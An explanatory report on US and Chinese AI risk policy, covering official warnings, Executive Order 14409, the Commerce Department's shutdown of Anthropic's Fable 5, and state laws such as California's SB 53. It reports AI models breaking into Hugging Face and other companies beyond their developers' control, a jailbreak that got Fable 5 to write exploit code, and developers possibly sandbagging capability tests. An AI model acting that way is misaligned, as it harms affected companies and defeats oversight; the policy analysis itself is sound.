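# Are the United States and China acting on the AI dangers their officials name?

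## Which AI dangers have American and Chinese officials named?

Since early 2025, senior officials in the United States and China, whose companies build the most capable AI systems, have said publicly that these systems could do great harm. They have warned of AI that escapes human control, attacks on water and power networks, terrorists with powerful models, and accidental wars. Both governments have also called for cooperation. Other officials have dismissed the dangers, and some officials have both warned of them and dismissed them within a few weeks. Judging whether the two governments act on their warnings first requires knowing what the warnings were, who gave them and with how much authority.

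### Frontier models and who builds them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (Zhou Li 周力, 2026) highlights the Chinese companies Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, ranked fourth among 189 models in one independent comparison at the time.

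All three Chinese companies publish open-weight models. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during its training. Once a company publishes them, anyone can run or alter the model, and the company cannot recall it. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private and sell access over the internet, but Meta, another American company, published the weights of its Muse Glimmer model in August 2026. Whether a model's weights are public matters for several of the dangers below. According to Zhou, Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a test of reasoning about software vulnerabilities.

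In September 2026 the Trump administration renamed AI "super intelligence", or SI, a change that Talking Points Memo's *Trump's Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'* traces to an executive order. According to the White House, as cited in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), China agreed to use the label too, though the Chinese foreign ministry still used "AI" in its English account of the talks. Elsewhere "superintelligence" means AI far beyond human ability, but when American officials speak of a "superintelligence" dialogue with China, they mean talks about AI in general.

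### Loss of control

Loss of control means an AI system acting against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot reliably stop or correct. Chinese Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang gave an early, broader warning at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025. He compared AI development to driving on an expressway, where a driver who doubts the brakes will not feel safe accelerating. He said that if countries slid into "a disorderly competition", it would become a "gray rhino", meaning a highly probable but neglected danger.

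Ding was answering a question after his speech, according to the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai's *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025). His words carry more weight than such an answer normally would, because he is one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top body, and the government published its own account of the answer. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, a newsletter from an organisation that follows Chinese AI policy, adds that top officials have rarely called a specific risk a gray rhino, and that when they earlier used the term about finance, the government also took concrete action. Concordia AI also noted that a warning against racing fits Beijing's standing complaint about American export controls, so it served more than one purpose.

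On 24 September 2026, President Xi Jinping stood beside Donald Trump at the White House before their closed talks and said both countries had the capability and the responsibility to ensure that AI development "is always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) describes this as the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

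No one in China outranks Xi, and party writers treat his speeches as the line to follow. But he described no particular failure or remedy, and almost any government could sign the phrase he used. Roytburg (2026) points out in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the phrase nearly repeated what speakers had told the UN Security Council a day earlier.

The plainest Chinese statement comes from a much less senior source, an essay on the problems of governing AI globally in the 16 November 2026 issue of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing Yuan 青原, 2026) says that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraint. It adds that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with what humans expect, and that there could even be major safety risks that threaten human survival. Eleven days later,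 Qiushi's website repeated the passage word for word in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (求是网, 2026), so the wording is unlikely to have been a mistake.

An essay in a party journal shows what the party is willing to have its members read and repeat, but it doesn't order any ministry to act. Qing Yuan's proposals are also oddly mild given the dangers the essay describes. Qing Yuan calls for red lines, risk monitoring and emergency response systems, and for keeping AI under human control, but advises starting international cooperation with less sensitive topics, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief, and building trust from there. The essay lists joint risk assessment and control of military AI among the areas where distrust between the major powers has made progress hard.

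Standards documents carry less political weight than any of this but are closer to engineering practice. In January 2025 TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, circulated a draft map of 24 existing and future AI safety standards, a step towards carrying out the AI Safety Governance Framework it had issued four months earlier. Concordia AI found that the draft listed loss of control as a subject for new standards and proposed a guide to building "guardrails" against it, but could not tell whether anyone was writing the guide. Such a draft is good evidence that technical officials take a danger seriously enough to plan for it, but it does not show that any company has changed what it does.

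American officials have been vaguer about this danger. The nearest statement is from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led the AI talks with Beijing. On 10 November 2026 he told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices on pre-release testing, which means checking a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before it is available outside the developer. He also expected them to exchange best practices on "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These were prepared remarks by a cabinet secretary a week before a summit, so they are a fair guide to the administration's negotiating position. Bessent did not say that AI systems might escape human control. He also offered no limit on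 the speed of development, as The Yeshiva World's *NO ILLUSIONS* noted.

### Cyberattacks and access by terrorists

Qing Yuan is again the most specific about cyberattacks. The essay states that in 2026 criminals used AI to automate break-ins at water and power systems in a number of cities around the world, and that the attacks were traced to several countries. It names no city or attacker, so the claim is hard to check. American officials address the danger through a legal category, the "covered frontier model", which means a model whose hacking ability passes a classified government threshold.

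One incident shows that this danger doesn't fit a simple contrast between safe closed models and risky open ones. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, later told the UN Security Council that safeguards in closed American models had blocked his team's requests for help defending itself. The team used an open-weight Chinese model instead, as Roytburg reports.

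Bessent has emphasized who holds the models. In May 2026, just after Trump's visit to Beijing, he told CNBC that talks with China would look for best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", according to Semafor. Nonstate actors include terrorists, criminal gangs and anyone else who does not work for a government. Bessent gave no details, and a television interview is not a binding commitment, but four months later the two governments did set up the AI dialogue, their official talks on AI risks and benefits.

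The stated aim of keeping AI models away from terrorists conflicts with how Chinese companies release their models. It requires controlling access to a model, and a company gives up that control when it publishes the model's weights. Xi's wording at the September talks was less specific and avoids this conflict. He said the two countries can "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". Qing Yuan acknowledges part of the problem, writing that criminals use open-source tools to mass-produce false content and that models have become easy to misuse.

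### Biological and chemical weapons

Ding, Xi and Bessent did not explicitly name AI-aided biological or chemical weapons in the speeches described here. Bessent's remark about nonstate actors could cover them. Ding mentioned biosecurity, but only to praise the UN's record on it as a model for governing AI.

A senior researcher at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with close ties to the security authorities, did raise the danger in a December 2024 essay on AI and national security. According to Concordia AI, the essay's recommendations include preventing the misuse of AI in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear fields. The essay shows what people near the security services discuss, but the researcher does not speak for the government. At the Security Council in September 2026, the clearest proposal came from a company executive, Anthropic's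 head Dario Amodei, who suggested a ban on using AI to make biological weapons as a first small agreement that every country could accept.

### War by mistake

Qing Yuan also describes how AI could lead to a war nobody chose. Armed forces are deploying autonomous weapons faster, and AI in command systems shortens the time for decisions. As a result, an algorithm's error could escalate a conflict before people have time to correct it. The essay adds that existing international law is poorly suited to autonomous weapons and leaves it unclear who is responsible for war crimes.

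Bessent was more diplomatic, saying in November that the AI dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He could have meant a military false alarm, a cyberattack that one side wrongly blames on the other, or something less dramatic. The planned incident channel, a direct line for either government to warn the other of a serious AI incident, would address the same worry.

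### Statements that play the danger down

At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States then declined to sign the summit's closing statement, which China and about sixty others endorsed. Concordia AI describes that statement as mainly a case for AI development, with safety as a condition, so the refusal is weak evidence of how Washington views any particular danger. Vance's speech was still a deliberate message to foreign governments that they should not expect Washington to lead on safety.

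Trump has been blunter and less consistent. In early September 2026 he said he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). After several heads of AI companies called for slower development, he wrote on social media that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". In the same post, he wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" and of the "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" the government already held over the companies (The New Daily, 2026, *Trump*).

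On 24 September, hours before he received Xi, Trump wrote in a post that Roytburg quotes that super intelligence would be a big topic, but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". He claimed that China took the same view, and ended with the best-known line, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Given the earlier post, this seems to mean that prosecutors and existing law are enough.

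The claim about China looks doubtful, because Xi spoke that same day of managing AI and keeping it under human control. Trump's post also did not fully match what his own side was doing. Bessent, who had met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York earlier that week, said the United States had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) quotes a Chinese foreign ministry readout in which Trump tells Xi that AI "concerns the future of humanity". The White House had not published its own readout by the next morning, so only China's account supports that quote.

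A presidential post has no legal force, but it matters because Trump decides which orders to sign. His position can change within weeks, however. In a CBS interview broadcast on 8 November, he called the risks manageable and said "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, which he said has none. *涉AI，特朗普最新表态* (Global Times 环球时报, 2026) carried a reply from Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who said China had already built a fairly complete system of AI regulation.

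Some Chinese writers also play down the danger. In June 2026 the party journal *Hongqi Wengao* (红旗文稿) printed a piece by Yang Jianlei as one of three expert contributions under the title *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*. Yang argued that AI is a tool of production with no will or consciousness of its own, and that panic about machines replacing humans is confused and could lead to strategic misjudgement. The editors offered the set for readers' reference, so it carries less authority than a signed essay in *Qiushi*.

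Yang did not call the panic American. Qing Yuan accuses "certain countries" of stretching the idea of security to justify export controls and exclusive clubs, an accusation that plainly fits Washington. Qing Yuan is objecting to the use of safety as a pretext for withholding technology. One can make that objection and still believe the danger is real, and the same essay treats a threat to human survival as possible.

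### From statement to action

Five levels of action separate a warning from a working safeguard. AI-enabled cyberattack can serve as the example.

1. Statement: an official or an official publication names the danger, as Qing Yuan did with the attacks on water and power systems.
2. Commitment: a government promises to do something about it. Trump and Xi reached this level in September 2026 when they agreed to create the incident channel, which would cover a serious cyberattack.
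3. Institution or procedure: a body or a settled way of working exists. Trump's executive order of June 2026, which set up voluntary evaluation of frontier models according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, belongs here.
4. Binding rule: someone must obey and faces consequences for refusing. Voluntary evaluation falls short of this, because a developer can say no.
5. Evidence of use: someone has applied the rule or procedure to a real case, for instance by testing a particular model, holding back a release or sending an alert.

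Each measure is also either joint or one-sided. The incident channel is joint because both governments agreed to it. The June order is one-sided, and would remain so even if Beijing adopted an identical one the next day, because neither government would have promised the other anything. Joint measures also raise the problem of verification, or how each government can check that the other is keeping its commitment.

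## What has the US government done about them?

The Trump administration has acted mainly on one of these dangers, AI-enabled hacking. It has set up a voluntary review of new models, under rules it has kept secret. Its most forceful act came outside that review, in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export-control law against two Anthropic models and the public lost access to the main one for almost three weeks. Trump has not ordered a comparable review for the danger of losing control of AI.

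### A hands-off policy until April 2026

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump repealed Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, which had required developers of the largest models to report their safety-test results to the government. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In July the administration published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists the plan alongside orders against "woke" AI in government and, in December, state AI laws.

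The Action Plan recommended that CAISI evaluate how much frontier models could help with cyberattacks and with making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. It also proposed research into controlling AI systems. These were tasks for government agencies, and the plan did not require developers to change their practices.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company withheld it from the public but gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from a left-leaning think tank, names Mythos as the trigger for the order Trump signed in June. Lewis Brisbois' *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and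 cybersecurity*, a law firm's client note, calls the order "a notable departure" for this administration and also attributes the change to new frontier models. By 11 May the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) had already written to Trump to praise his "reported intent to screen frontier AI models" before release.

Trump nearly backed out of signing the order. The White House abandoned a signing planned for 21 May, and *What the new AI cybersecurity order signals for content licensing* (Duque, 2026) describes visible disagreement inside the administration about how far to go. In *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, one critic finds the final order almost identical to the leaked draft that Trump had rejected as too regulatory. The only major change was that the government's time with a new model fell from 90 days to 30. The critic saw the order as a surprising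 win for officials worried about safety, but thought it was a mistake because it prepared the ground for licensing.

### What the June order provides

The White House's five-page *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2026) opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation", then acknowledges that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations".

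The order imposes binding duties only on the government. Trump gave the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, 30 days to issue directives that federal agencies must follow. He also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where agencies and companies would share the software flaws they find and decide which to repair first. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the order relies on existing budgets and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse.

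In Section 3, on frontier models, Trump gave the Treasury, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) until 1 August to produce a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. They also had to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" and design a voluntary framework for the developers of such models. The director of the NSA, the Defense Department's codebreaking and network-security agency, decides which models are covered after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The order contains no score, test or example from which an outsider could work out the threshold.

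Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that Trump could not lawfully have imposed one anyway, because the order cites no statute that would allow it and the courts would have blocked the attempt. The disclaimer denies officials any new power under Section 3 but does not remove the powers they already hold under other laws, which a later clause expressly preserves.

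### One model's route through the process

Suppose a developer is finishing a model called Kestrel, which can break into well-defended company networks without human help. At this stage, the company may ask the government whether Kestrel counts as a covered frontier model, but it doesn't have to, because the order gives no agency the power to demand a copy.

If the company asks, the NSA runs the classified benchmark and the director decides whether the label applies. The NSA shares its assessments "as appropriate", so the company may learn little about how Kestrel performed. The order provides no appeal, but the company has little need for one because the label alone imposes no duty.

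The company can then give the government access to Kestrel for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Under the order's wording, those partners would get Kestrel after the government but before the public, though news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release. The company could decline at this point, or offer three days, since 30 is a maximum.

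The company and the government would next choose the trusted partners together. These would be organisations that run critical infrastructure, such as utilities or banks, and they could use Kestrel to find security flaws in their own systems. The company could also refuse this step and pick its own early customers. The order sets no minimum period between the partners' access and public release.

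If the NSA's testers discovered that Kestrel could shut down a regional power grid, Section 3 would give them no power to stop the release. It also does not specify what should happen after a bad result. The company could even publish Kestrel's weights. A Chinese developer such as Moonshot AI has no reason to enter the process.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his Commerce Department showed that it could take a model off the market by other means. On 9 June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). They used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

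The government learned of Amazon's report. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says an official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, including its own foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

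Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day, complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said this should be done under a statute with a transparent and fair process.

Transformer argues that officials wanted Americans to lose access to the models too, and used export controls knowing that Anthropic could comply only by shutting off access entirely. The official also told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. This supports Transformer's reading, because it is a reason to keep a hacking tool from everyone, including Americans.

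Lutnick's legal case was weak. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions he cited. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, in the export regulations, lets the department tell a particular company that it needs a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick wrote that officials feared this, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, but his letter covered all foreign nationals, whatever their country or purpose.

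It was also unclear whether Anthropic had exported anything. When someone in Toronto uses Fable 5, the model's weights stay on the company's servers. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill to give it power over remote access was still before Congress.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best available reply, which is that access might amount to handing over the technology because foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training their own model on its answers (distillation). The essay finds this a stretch, because the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States expressly exempts the version of a program that computers run, even though someone can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. On 18 June the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published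 a letter to Lutnick that called the action "a significant new application of export control authorities".

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No court ruled on the department's theory, so the department can try it again.

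Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June he allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his finding that talks with the company had "yielded significant progress". On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July, 19 days after it became unavailable. According to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), Anthropic promised in exchange to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

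After the shutdown, Fable 5 returned with a new filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the filter blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases but also refuses more harmless requests from programmers. The same account weakens the case for the shutdown, because it reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also reports that, by all accounts, the abilities in Amazon's report were nothing new. The government had taken away a model whose demonstrated hacking abilities attackers could get from other models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

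Officials may also have had other motives. The Center for American Progress points out that the Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic since February and had tried to label it a "supply chain risk". The center accepts that another administration might have taken similar action against Mythos, but sees little reason to give this one the benefit of the doubt.

### Voluntary in name?

OpenAI's next release suggests that the industry had taken notice. On 26 June, at the government's request, the company launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, whose names it shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The administration cleared the model in early July, and OpenAI released it on 9 July. Lutnick used the language of a licensing office when he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic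 to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

The Center for American Progress concludes that the government now runs a de facto licensing system without authority from Congress. The two cases support that conclusion, except that a licensing system normally has a standard that applicants can read and a rule that applies to all of them. Here officials made one binding decision about one company's models and one request that another company chose to accept.

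The June letter ranks higher on the five-level scale than anything else the US government has done about a named danger, because Anthropic had to obey it and did. It is less impressive as a safeguard, because a developer could not have known in advance what would trigger it. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, said on LinkedIn that the episode showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", CyberScoop reports.

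### A framework that few people have read

The framework was supposed to replace this improvising with a repeatable process. On 3 August a White House official told reporters that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the White House would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start to use it.

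The next day, officials reviewed the document in Washington with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and some smaller companies. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, calls this document the current draft and says it was unclear whether it was finished. The White House had no plans to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

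The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (2026) reports that officials largely left out smaller and open-source developers. Those companies must guess at a standard their biggest competitors have read. Representative Lori Trahan, who is sponsoring a bill to put a civilian agency in charge, said AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus" (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026).

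Pressure to publish the framework grew in September. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). More than two dozen groups then wrote to Trump asking him to publish it. Their letter, which is on the website of Americans for Responsible Innovation, was signed by groups as different as Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for lower taxes and less regulation, and the consumer group Public Citizen.

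The White House still had not published its framework for testing AI models on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, or on 13 October, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions*. The October date is the latest confirmation, and there is no sign of publication since. There is also no public evidence that any model has gone through the finished process. Companies have acknowledged government reviews of Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber, but these all took place before the August deadline. The framework therefore counts as a procedure without evidence of use, though companies may be using it in private without outsiders being able to tell.

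Trump's renaming order of 29 September did not change this, although the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents it as the start of an "Era of Super Intelligence". Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that technology executives signed a separate accord the same day. According to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Vice President Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

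### Should the review be secret and voluntary?

The administration has hardly defended the secrecy in public, but there is a good reason to classify the NSA's benchmark. If the agency published its hacking tests, developers could train their models to score below the threshold, and foreign intelligence services would learn which abilities worry the agency most. Those risks do not explain why the White House should hide the procedure, such as how long a review lasts or who can become a trusted partner.

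The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) uses that distinction. Its main criticism is that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. Mingyan Liu, who wrote it, suggests bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and staff and do not depend on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would keep the final decision, and the tests could stay classified. Liu also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to publish criteria for trusted partners, because outsiders cannot currently judge whether an organisation deserves early access to a powerful hacking tool.

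Liu concedes that an extra assessor would take time and money. It would also do nothing about a developer that doesn't take part. The Congressional Research Service raises that problem too, and says 30 days may be too short to find what matters.

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argued for a voluntary system in the spring, warning that any administration would use a regulatory "choke point" as a political tool. It preferred that developers share models with new abilities a few weeks before release, which needs no new law. As the institute had feared, the administration used a choke point in June against a company it was feuding with, Anthropic, but it did so under a supposedly voluntary system. That system left Anthropic without the notice, published standard and right of appeal that a licensing statute could have provided.

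### What CAISI and the FTC can do

CAISI is the civilian alternative to the NSA and has more experience with AI developers. Anthropic and OpenAI have given it models to test before release since 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute. The James Madison Institute reports that many other leading developers agreed in spring 2026 to do the same. All of these arrangements are voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not require anyone to publish the results.

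In its best-documented recent work, CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after Anthropic changed them. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers had found strong the safeguards whose supposed weakness had led Lutnick to act.

The June order does not mention CAISI. It gives CAISI's parent body, NIST, only a consulting role in the new review and provides no extra staff or money for testing. The Congressional Research Service finds it unclear what resources the agencies would have for technical work such as building the benchmark. The government has given its newest procedure to an intelligence agency, while its specialist AI testers depend on the voluntary cooperation of the companies they test.

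Unlike CAISI, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can compel companies to answer its questions. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company overstated its safeguards to customers, the FTC could sue, or negotiate a settlement that commits the company to a security programme and years of outside audits.

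The subpoenas could bring out documents that no voluntary review would produce. But such a case concerns what a company has already promised and how it has treated its customers. It would be much harder to bring one against a developer that openly described its model as dangerous and released it anyway. The subpoenas also do not require any company to test its next model.

### The dangers the order leaves out

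Executive Order 14409 is entirely about hacking. The benchmark measures only "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing a pathogen would not be covered. The order does not mention accidental war, or the biological and chemical weapons that the Action Plan had listed a year earlier.

The government's measures address terrorists and other nonstate actors only indirectly. Trump told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud. This is the "guardrail" he meant when he named the Justice Department in September. The threat of prosecution may deter criminals within reach of American police, but it does little about a group abroad that downloads an open-weight model. Section 3 contains no restriction on publishing such models.

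The order does not mention loss of control. The Congressional Research Service sees a wider shift from the safety of AI systems themselves, which Biden's order had addressed, to protection against outside threats such as cyberattacks. The closest thing to a requirement on control is in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which Trump signed on 5 June. In it, he told the national security agencies to make sure that the AI systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". This instruction does not cover the systems that developers build and run for themselves.

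The July hacks show why this omission matters. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic confirmed three similar break-ins by its own models, Forlini reports. The NSA's benchmark could have shown that such models were able to break into a company's systems, but it was not designed to test whether they would do so against their developers' wishes, or whether anyone could stop them in time. The 30-day window also counts back from a planned release, so it may never apply to a model that a company keeps for internal use, no matter how much damage the model could do from inside the company.

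## What do Congress and the US states require?

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law on frontier AI. The binding rules come from the states, above all California. California's law covers biological weapons, some cyberattacks and loss of control, and it applies even to models that a company uses only internally. It mostly requires developers to write their own safety plans and follow them. Three pending bills in Congress would go further and let the government block a dangerous model.

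### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It is the milder successor to SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed a year earlier. That bill would have required extensive testing before launch and a way to shut models down, and it would have made developers liable for harm even if they had not been careless. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* describes the new law as one that puts transparency first and requires no shutdown switch or fixed testing regime.

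A company is a "frontier developer" if it has trained a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The compute threshold is a weak point because the amount of computing used to train a model is only a rough guide to what the model can do. A company that finds a more efficient way to train could build an equally dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

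A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must also publish a transparency report with each new model and protect employees who report dangers. It must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its risk assessments for models it uses internally. Those models may never go through the federal review under Executive Order 14409.

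The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

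These match the legislature's worries about "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control," quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). But the part on cyberattacks is narrower than the legislature's phrase. A criminal who directs a model through each step of a break-in is arguably supplying the human oversight, so the attack might not count.

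Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the state laws with a federal draft, explains that the state definitions generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. They also cover cases where a model uses deception to evade its developer's controls or monitoring. So a developer might not have to report a model that broke into another company's network, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, if the model caused no such harm and did not deceive the developer.

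California's fines are also small. *A View From DC*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, puts the caps in the state laws at between $1 million and $3 million, with California's at $1 million. That is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The law would require the developer of Kestrel, the imaginary model that could shut down a power grid, to publish its risk framework and follow it, but it gives no official the power to stop a release.

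### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act closely follows SB 53, with the same $500 million threshold for large developers and nearly the same definitions. But it gives those developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois lawmakers passed a third such measure, SB 315, in spring 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

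*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus behind this approach, in which developers write and publish safety frameworks. The consensus is about disclosure, and describing a danger does not by itself reduce it. But a published plan gives regulators, employees and journalists something to hold the company to.

### The fight over overriding state laws

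Since 2025, Trump has tried to stop the states from regulating AI. That summer, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. In an executive order signed on 11 December 2025, Trump told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to identify the laws it found most objectionable.

The Justice Department set up its task force on 9 January 2026. The Commerce Department's list was due on 11 March. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that the list was still not public in April and that Democrats had introduced a bill to repeal the order. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the task force has to persuade a judge that a law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 all appear to have survived until at least October 2026, when people in Washington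 were still arguing about whether a federal bill should override them.

Only Congress can settle the matter by statute, by overriding state law, which lawyers call preemption. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It copied much of the states' approach and raised the maximum penalty to $1 million per violation per day, according to IAPP. In exchange, it would have preempted state law, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that this could include all three frontier laws.

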